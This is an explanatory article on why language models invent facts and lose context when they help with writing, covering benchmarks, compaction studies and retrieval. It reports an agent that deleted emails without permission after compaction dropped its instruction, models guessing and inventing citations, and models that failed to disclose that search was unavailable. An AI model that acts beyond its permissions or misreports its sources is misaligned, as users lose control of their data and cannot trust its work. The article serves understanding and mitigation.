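# Hallucination and lost context when language models help with writing

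## What can go wrong when a language model helps with writing?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after being trained on a very large collection of writing. People use it, mostly through chat applications such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft reports, essays and books and to revise their own writing. The prose usually reads well, but two reliability faults have persisted across generations of models. Models invent facts, quotations and sources. They also ignore, contradict or alter text that the writer gave them or that they generated a few pages earlier.

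### Tokens and the context window

Models read and write text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives an average of about three quarters of a word per token in English. GovTech Singapore's course notes *Tokens* divide "She loves ice-cream" into five tokens: "She", "loves", "ice", the hyphen and "cream". During training, a model learns the statistical relationships between tokens. It then writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, given everything before it, and adding it to the text. This continues until the answer is complete, and no step in the process checks whether the finished sentences are true.

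The context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares it to a "working memory", separate from the data the model was trained on. The writer's latest message takes up only a small part of it. The window also has to hold the application's own instructions, every earlier message and answer, any uploaded files, and the answer in progress, including the "thinking" text that many models generate before they answer. Users can't see some of this text. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the company's programming tool Claude Code loads about 4,200 tokens of hidden instructions before anything else.

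The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, of which at most 128,000 can be output. Anthropic's current models take 1 million and have the same limit on a single answer.

A manuscript of 80,000 words, an ordinary length for a novel, comes to about 107,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Other models split text into smaller pieces. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page equates 1 million tokens with roughly 555,000 words, which makes the same manuscript about 144,000 tokens. That still fits easily in the context window, but each full revision adds another copy to the conversation. Suppose the author pastes in the manuscript and asks for a complete revised version. The revision exceeds the output limit, so it takes two answers, and the conversation now holds two copies, or 288,000 tokens. After five revisions, the six copies occupy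 864,000 tokens and a sixth revision will not fit, even without counting the tokens used by the author's comments, the hidden instructions and the thinking.

Applications often accept far less text than the model could handle. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed the free version of ChatGPT with a context window of 27,000 tokens, about a quarter of that manuscript's length. OpenAI estimated that about 12 pages of the user's own text would fit.

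### Four writing jobs

The risks depend a good deal on the task. If a writer asks for an article on the history of canals and supplies no material, the model drafts from general knowledge. Every date and citation comes from its training, and the main danger is that it will make some up. If the writer supplies documents and asks for a briefing based on them, the model drafts from sources. It can still make things up, but it can also misreport a document or overlook one.

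A model that continues a long text has to make chapter 12 agree with chapters 1 to 11, most of which it may have written itself. In revision, the writer already has a text that is largely right and wants part of it changed, so the model can do damage by changing the rest.

### Invented facts and sources

Researchers use the word hallucination for content that a model presents as fact although neither the supplied sources nor the world supports it. The definition shifted as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended text, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Work on summarising distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that the source cannot confirm. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of both: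 a summary that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome is intrinsic, and one that adds that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest is extrinsic. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), describes a later division into factuality errors, which conflict with known facts, and faithfulness errors, in which the output drifts from the input, violates the user's instructions or contradicts itself. Many faithfulness errors are better treated as lost context, because a writer deals with a forgotten instruction differently from a made-up source.

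For writing that cites its sources, *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of factual claims and citations in conversations of several turns, makes a more practical distinction. A reference failure means that the cited source does not exist or that its details are wrong. A content failure means that the source exists but does not support what the text says. In the paper's example of a content failure, a model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited the right paper with the right details, but SimpleQA's creators had required answers that do not change over time. To catch the error, someone would have to read the cited paper, not just confirm that it exists.

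Content failures were also far more common. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions without web search, 38.6% of its claims failed on the reference and 83.9% failed on the content (a claim can fail both ways). Fan and colleagues built the test to be hard, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the rates are a poor guide to an average draft today. The imbalance matters more to a writer, because checking that each cited work exists doesn't catch the more common content failures.

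*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* points out that whether invention is a fault depends on the task. A novelist who asks for a fishing village with a disgraced harbourmaster wants the model to make things up. But a passage that contradicts something established elsewhere in the same text is a consistency error, which is a fault in a novel as well as in a report. If chapter 2 establishes that the harbourmaster cannot swim, a scene in chapter 9 where the harbourmaster swims to someone's rescue is a mistake, unless the author means it as a revelation.

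### Lost context

Context loss is the failure to use earlier text. It can happen in three ways that need different fixes, though the result tends to look like carelessness in each case.

Some text never reaches the model. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the application places only the first 110,000 tokens of a long document in the context window. It puts the rest in a search index, from which it fetches passages that seem relevant to a question. At about three-quarters of a word per token, an 80,000-word manuscript just fits, but the last 7,500 or so words of a 90,000-word manuscript, very likely the ending, are available only through search. The application also does not process images in files other than PDFs. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a manual with visible text in its header, footer and footnote. Software that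 extracted only the body of the file dropped all three, so the model's summary omitted the manual's pressure limit, with no sign that anything was missing.

Other text reaches the model but later drops out of its context. Some chat applications discard the oldest messages first. Others use compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter summary to make room. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether standing instructions, which should apply to everything afterwards, survive compaction. On average, only 17% did. In one experiment, they told an AI agent with access to an inbox to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. The loss is easy to miss because the task itself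 carried on smoothly.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a similar bias in real programming sessions, where compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Neither team tested prose, but a style sheet consists almost entirely of rules about how to work and what to leave alone, so there is good reason to expect compaction to drop those rules often too.

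Finally, a model may have the text in its context window and still fail to use it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows, an effect known as "context rot", so a bigger window does not fully solve the problem.

### One report, three versions

An invented example illustrates the faults. A charity that provides free breakfasts in 14 schools wants a ten-page report for its funders. The writer gives a chat application a list of three sources: the local council's evaluation, a survey of parents, and a budget in a Word file. She adds a style sheet that requires "pupils" rather than "students" and a source number after every figure. It also forbids changes to the recommendations, whose wording the trustees have agreed.

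The first draft reads smoothly but contains three errors. It cites a nonexistent 2021 journal article on breakfast clubs, complete with volume and page numbers, which is a reference failure. It also states, with the correct source number, that attendance rose at every school, although the council's evaluators found a rise at only nine of the 14. This is a content failure. Finally, it gives the cost of a breakfast as £2.40 instead of £1.85. This error has two causes. The application extracted only the body of the file, so the model never received the footnote where the charity's accountant had put the correct figure, and the model then invented a replacement.

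The writer corrects all this, pastes the corrected report into the same chat and asks for a version a third shorter. The conversation now contains the sources, two drafts and a lot of discussion, and the application compacts it into a summary that keeps the task but reduces the style sheet to "clear, professional tone". The shortened report uses "students" throughout and says funders "should extend" the scheme, where the corrected report said they "should consider extending" it. Both changes result from context lost during compaction.

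She restores the wording and starts a second revision in a new chat, pasting in the report, the sources and the full style sheet. She tells the model that two more schools have joined the scheme, bringing the total to 16. The model updates the introduction but leaves "14 schools" in the section on staffing. It had both her instruction and the old figure in its context window, so this consistency error comes from text that was present but unused. It also drops a sentence explaining that the £1.85 excludes staff time.

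Asking the model whether anything is missing may not recover that sentence. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested whether models can detect omitted text, found that the models of the time did poorly and that fewer omissions made the task harder, so a single lost sentence is close to the hardest case.

Real cases are messier than this example but similar. Corpas, an academic who uses language models for papers and grant applications, reports plausible numbers that don't match the data, old content left in after a revision, technical terms used inconsistently, and claims that go beyond the evidence.

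### How a lost detail becomes an invented one

The £2.40 breakfast is an example of both lost context and hallucination. When a model has lost a detail such as a price, it often fills in a plausible number based on its training, which leaves no visible gap in the sentence.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, measured this kind of gap-filling in a small pilot. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, received a short pack of reference material and a three-part question, and the pack usually covered only one or two of the parts. For example, a university applicant might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score is required and whether an average of 70% is enough, while the pack covers only the degree and the English score. On the parts the pack didn't cover, the models made unsupported claims 71% and 90% of the time. When Mohammadi added one sentence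 telling them to answer only from the material and to admit where it didn't cover a part, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. A stricter model grading the same answers put the rates at 2% and 9%.

The pilot's 30 cases were all by one person and were requests for advice rather than drafting jobs. It also counted additions that happened to be true. Even so, a drop of that size suggests that much gap-filling reflects what the writer asked for, and that a model can abstain, which means answering "I don't know" or leaving a gap instead of guessing.

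Apart from the extra sentence, the remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". Under the stricter grading, this kind of unsupported addition affected 17% and 19% of the parts that the material did cover. The same kind of error turned a claim about nine schools into a claim about all of them, and Mohammadi found that both human and automatic graders had trouble spotting it.

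The added sentence can be lost in a long session, because it is a standing instruction, and Wang and colleagues saw compaction discard standing instructions. A writer could start with the rule in force and be working without it some hours later.

A model can also repeat or build on its own inventions, because whatever it writes becomes part of the context for what comes next. In the conversations that Fan and colleagues studied, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. If the charity's writer had missed the invented journal article in the first draft, it would have gone into the next chat as part of her own report, with nothing to distinguish it from the genuine sources.

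## Why do language models invent facts and sources?

Language models invent things largely because of how developers train and test them. Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025) give a detailed account of how this happens in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which makes false statements even if every sentence it learned from was true. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant and try to remove such errors, but the tests they use to measure progress mostly reward guessing.

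### From writing statements to judging them

Deciding whether a statement is valid is a form of binary classification, which researchers have studied for decades, so they know a good deal about when it fails. Kalai and colleagues show that every text generator can also serve as this kind of classifier, so whatever makes the classifier fail also makes the generator produce errors.

To build the classifier, they divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, which contain |V| and |E| texts respectively. The training distribution, p, is the probability of each text in the kind of writing the model learns from, and p̂ ("p-hat") is the distribution the model has learned. They assume that p gives errors zero probability, so the training data contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

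The classification task, which they call Is-It-Valid, mixes valid texts and errors in equal shares. The valid half follows p, and the other half consists of errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a text if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv. The theorem then gives a minimum for the model's own error rate:

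err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ (delta), measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces texts that the classifier accepts and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model that gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by scaling that probability down or up.

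The factor of 2 comes from how the two tasks count mistakes. In the classification task, the |E| errors together make up half of the examples, so each one counts for 1/(2|E|). The classifier accepts an error only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The classifier can also wrongly reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected texts about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The valid texts among them can take up at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| altogether, so the rest goes to errors.

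For example, suppose that no training document gives a certain person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates, so |E| = 364, and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V| = 2. A model that has learned only to answer with some date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. In the training distribution, people answer such questions with the right date, so it makes up half of the classification task, and rejecting it makes err_iiv 1/2. The classifier accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 2/364 − 0, or about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

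The proof applies to any model that matches the statistics of its training text, whether or not the model writes one token at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

Developers cannot list the facts missing from a model's training data, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how much is missing. The share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of being a new species.

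Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts, meaning facts such as birthdays that no pattern predicts. Let N be the number of training examples and sr, the singleton rate, the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the singleton rate is 0.20, and the simple version of the result is that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The other terms lower this a little. With 100 million training examples and δ at zero, the bound is about 18%.

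A model may well recall a birthday that appeared only once in its training text, perhaps in an obituary. The number of such birthdays indicates how many others never appeared there. National capitals, by contrast, appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters hard to count. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out first and correctly answered 1. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. The theorem doesn't cover these because it assumes that text is free of errors.

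### Why a model that abstains can escape

Suppose the model in the birthday example always answers "I don't know", and so makes no errors. The classifier accepts only that response, which the model always gives and the training distribution never contains, so δ is 1. The theorem's bound falls to slightly below zero and no longer rules out any error rate.

To abstain, a model must therefore depart from the statistics of its training text, and post-training makes this possible. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy. Later training can weaken that match because it optimizes for goals other than predicting text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. The bound explains why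 a base model invents things, but it doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for a finished assistant.

### Why finished models still guess

Even a finished model that can abstain often guesses, and common grading rules favor guessing. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of a date would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

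*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, published in *Nature*, adds an experiment that tests two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

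The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, while its errors rose to 76.7%. Fewer than one in ten of its additional answers were right. The two models evidently had about the same knowledge but had differed in how readily they abstained.

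### When an answer is worth the risk

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, or c − ct > t − ct, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence, c, exceeds the threshold, t.

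With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and the model should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case where t = 0, and a threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points.

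Some school and university entrance exams penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream AI tests to do the same, with the penalty stated in each question so that a model can adjust to it. They doubt that adding specialised hallucination tests would help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

To see how scoring affects a useful fix, they tested a check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. With GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most people would accept that trade, but GPT-5 does worse with the check when models are ranked by accuracy, and so do the other three. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the check improved every model's score.

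Stating the penalty made all four models abstain more as the threshold rose, but without the check they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points their scores were negative, so they would have done better by never answering. Newer models may judge their own confidence better, but a writer who asks a model to state only what it is 75% sure of should still expect some guesses.

### Objections to the account

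Some theorists hold that hallucination is unavoidable no matter how models are graded. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) offers several proofs. One lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. Another proof relies on the halting problem. No program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, so a model that answers such questions with yes or no will make infinitely many mistakes.

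Neither proof gives the model credit for abstaining. The first counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the second allows only yes or no. Mohsin and colleagues do consider refusal, but they count it as a failure too, because it shows that the model is incomplete. They are right that no model can answer everything, but a writer doesn't need one that can. If the model leaves out a date it doesn't know, the draft is incomplete, but the gap won't mislead anyone.

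Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that invented references are harder for the theory to explain. A published work usually appears in many places, including its author's web page, library catalogues and other people's bibliographies. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues respond that neural networks store exact records poorly, and that a database filled from the same text would do better.

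Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references on 20 topics in computer science, without web access, and checked each one by hand. Among the papers that existed, the more often a paper had been cited, the more closely the model's reference matched the real record (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Accuracy began to improve at around 90 citations, and from around 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. It reproduced titles and first authors most easily. It needed far more exposure to learn journals, volumes and page numbers, and had hardly learned publication years at all.

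So frequency does matter for references, but even a paper that appears dozens of times in the training text, rather than once or twice, may come out garbled. Niimi gives an example of patchy memory in which GPT-4.1, asked for papers on a marketing technique, produced a nonexistent article with some authors from one real study, part of its title from another, and the name of a real journal. Citation counts are only a rough guide to what a training collection contains, and the study covers one older model and one field, but the pattern agrees with the reply that exact records are hard for a network to store.

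Another weakness is that the link between grading and behaviour rests mostly on reasoning. Kalai and colleagues show that common tests reward guessing, and that GPT-5-mini guesses when the instructions reward it. They did not test the link directly by training two otherwise identical models under different grading rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that developers compare scores when they choose data, training methods and models, so a change that makes a model more cautious appears to make it worse. This is plausible, and current test results show that developers have made quite different choices about caution.

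### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that models answer each one once, in their own words and without tools such as web search. The company reports three measures:

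- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, which also include partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The net score is the threshold rule with t = 0.5, since an error costs exactly as much as a correct answer earns.

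At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained or answered in part on the other 10%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 69% (22/32) of the questions it did not get right.

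Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together, these imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. The last column below applies the earlier example's penalty of 3 points per error, although neither model took the test under that rule.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if errors cost 3 |
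|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 45 |

(The second row adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.)

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of abstaining. If a wrong date in a report does three times as much harm as a right one does good, those wrong answers cancel nearly all the benefit of its correct ones, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores far higher. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, just 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate shows that a model abstains when it should, but is little evidence of how many questions it can answer.

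Models have improved a lot on this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test launched, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were barely above zero. The current version is slightly harder because the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Because the questions are difficult, an ordinary draft will contain a smaller share of errors than these figures might suggest.

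Not every release shows this improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5's net score on the earlier version of the test was 7 points higher than its predecessor's, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure. Fable 5.1 also answered more questions than Fable 5, but its net score did not change because the additional right and wrong answers cancelled out (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A writer would probably still find this worse, since they have to find and remove the wrong answers.

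The incentives have begun to change too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of the overall index it uses to rank models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding hallucination counts for another 5%. This is close to the penalty for guessing that Kalai and colleagues had wanted in headline scores. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions on which declining to answer still earns nothing.

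### Why drafting makes guessing more likely

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test one fact at a time, and a model can answer "I don't know." A request for a finished text is different because the form calls for specific details, which the model is left to fill in. A bibliography entry needs an author, a year and a page range. A paragraph about a charity's results needs a percentage, and a profile needs a quotation. Published examples in the training text rarely leave these details out.

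Niimi's experiment asked GPT-4.1 for exactly five papers per topic, with the author, year, title, journal, volume, number and pages of each, and told it to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Only 15 of the 100 references were completely correct. Another 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. One of the invented papers had four authors, a year, a title and a journal but no volume or page numbers. The model may have used the blanks for minor details while inventing the paper itself. Niimi tried only this prompt, so the results do not show how many errors the option to leave blanks prevented.

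Mohammadi's pilot had much better results: one sentence of instruction removed nearly all of the unsupported claims. The models there had a short pack of material to compare with the question, while GPT-4.1 had to judge how well it remembered a paper, which is harder. The difference suggests that telling a model it may leave a gap works best when the writer supplies the sources, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

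Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. If a model is 95% sure of each of the 20 facts in a profile, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is 36%. Refusing to write the whole profile would be useless, so the model has to abstain on individual claims, by leaving out a doubtful date, marking a gap or writing "in the early 1990s" when it doesn't know the year. Kalai and colleagues recognise that their scheme of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is too crude for this, because it counts a biography with one false statement as an error, just like a biography with ten. They also point out that users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, and a request for a biography gives the model no threshold to apply.

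The tests that involve longer writing also mostly favor giving an answer over admitting ignorance. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about form, such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, and gives no particular credit for admitting ignorance. WildBench, the one test of the ten that offers some credit for uncertainty, uses real requests from users and has another model grade the responses out of 10. Under its guidelines, a response that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" one that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A complete draft with an invented source could therefore score higher than an honest reply that the model has no source.

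Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives AI agents 120 tasks from legal practice, and a panel of three judges grades each document against a list of criteria. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, the judges also compare the document with the source files. If they find a material hallucination, the document gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

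## Do web search and retrieval stop the inventions?

Many chat applications now search the web or the writer's own files, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model writes, software fetches passages that seem relevant to the request and puts them in the context window, so the model doesn't have to rely on its training alone for facts. This prevents most invented references. It does less to prevent claims that go beyond their source, which are harder to notice when a real citation follows them.

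### From a folder of documents to a cited paragraph

Suppose the breakfast charity from the earlier example has a folder containing several hundred pages of evaluations, surveys and minutes. The writer asks a chat application for a section on school attendance, with citations.

The software first splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words each, which can separate a finding from its qualification. If one passage ends with "attendance rose by 4%" and the next begins "but only at schools that also changed their bus times", the software may fetch only the first. The draft then reports a general rise, even though its figure and page number are correct.

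Next, an embedding model, which is a separate and usually much smaller network, turns each passage into a vector. A vector is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand of them. Training has adjusted the embedding model so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The writer's request gets a vector too, and the software compares it with each passage by calculating their cosine similarity:

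cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

In this formula, q is the vector for the request and p is the vector for a passage. To calculate q · p, the software multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The length of a vector, |q| or |p|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Because the formula divides by both lengths, the score depends only on the vectors' directions. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

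With vectors of two numbers, the request might be (4, 3), a passage on attendance (3, 4) and a passage on kitchen costs (0, 2). The attendance passage scores (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and the kitchen costs passage scores (0 + 6)/(5 × 2) = 0.6. The software scores every passage and keeps the few that score highest.

The retrieval score reflects a passage's subject matter and is a poor guide to whether the passage is true, current or authoritative. The evaluators' finding that attendance rose at nine of the 14 schools would score about the same as an old press release claiming a rise at all of them. If the press release ranks higher, the model repeats its claim with a valid citation. A table of figures with no explanatory text may score too low for the software to fetch it.

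Keeping only the best passages works well when the answer is in one place, but badly for questions about a whole collection, such as what parents complained about most. The model might receive eight passages out of 900, which is enough to describe some complaints but not to count them, so any claim in the draft about "most parents" would be a guess.

When a model searches the web, the search engine makes the first selection and may return only short extracts. Fan and colleagues point out this weakness in SAFE, an earlier fact-checking program that relied on extracts from Google Search. Whether a model is checking facts or drafting text, the information that settles a question may be further down the page, in a table or a footnote, and an ambiguous extract can seem to confirm something false.

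Sometimes no search takes place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set tasks that would normally need a search but made the search tool unavailable. They counted how often the model's final message didn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. A writer who gets no warning could reasonably think that a draft written from the model's memory is based on research.

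Retrieved passages in the context window make accurate wording more likely, but nothing forces the model to stay within them. It can still add a date or a cause from its training, or include material from distractors, which are retrieved passages that are related but not needed. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently add unsupported or contradictory material even when they have the relevant text.

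Some systems have the model insert citations as it writes, while others match the finished sentences to retrieved passages afterwards. Either way, a citation shows which source the system linked to a claim, but nobody has yet checked whether the source supports it. A typical failure is a paragraph with four claims and one citation at the end, where the source supports only one of them.

### How HalluHard tests citations

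HalluHard, the test that separates reference failures from content failures, shows in the most detail what search can and can't fix. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. They used research papers published no later than 2023 so that the papers could have been in the models' training data. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations, and half had between 5 and 30.

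Each conversation has three turns. After each of the first two answers, another model generates a natural follow-up question based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of the three subjects outside programming and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject.

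An automatic judge checks each claim in up to five rounds of searching. It opens web pages and PDFs in full, splits them into blocks, and uses an embedding model to select the blocks closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. GPT-5-mini then decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. The reference fails if the year is wrong, and the content fails if the source supports only part of the claim.

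To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the content. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content. SAFE matched it on 94.0% of the references and 81.8% of the content.

The judge is less reliable on content partly because content is harder to assess. It also relies on retrieval, so it can miss the block that supports a claim and wrongly mark the claim as a failure. A difference of a few points therefore means little, but most of the differences that search makes are far larger.

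### What search fixed

Fan and colleagues tested two models, each with and without web search. The figures below are the percentages of claims that failed on the reference, the content or both, except for programming, where they are the percentages of whole answers containing at least one invented package, function or installation command.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
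|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, search halved Claude's failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by a little under a third. Most of the improvement came from research and medicine, where the models had done worst without search. On legal questions, search made no clear difference to GPT-5.2. Letting that model think before answering had helped more, reducing its failure rate from 46.4% to 33.5%. Claude did slightly worse at programming with search than without it.

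On the research questions, content failures remained common even with web search. Search cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Claude's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%.

With search, almost every failure involved the content. GPT-5.2's overall failure rate was 52.6%, so at most 1% of its claims had a faulty reference and nothing else wrong. A writer who looked up every reference and deleted the claims whose sources didn't exist or were cited with the wrong details would remove about one in eight of GPT-5.2's failures and one in four of Claude's, because the other failures cite real works with the right details.

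Fan and colleagues suggest that access to full texts explains much of this. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model can then get the title and authors right with access only to the abstract. Claude cited encyclopaedias and similar pages more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which probably explains some of the gap between them.

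This is a problem for anyone writing a literature review, because the model is least likely to have read the sources that readers would most respect. The writer can avoid it by downloading the important papers and giving them to the model.

### Errors that grow during a conversation

Outside programming, failure rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. A writer who asks for a draft, then a longer version, then a summary faces much the same risk. Checking the references after the first answer should prevent some of the later errors.

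Programming conversations showed the opposite pattern. They tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to a single function or an unusual case, which left less room for invention. Writing conversations can narrow or broaden, so asking a model to tighten one paragraph is probably safer than asking for "more detail and examples", although HalluHard did not compare the two.

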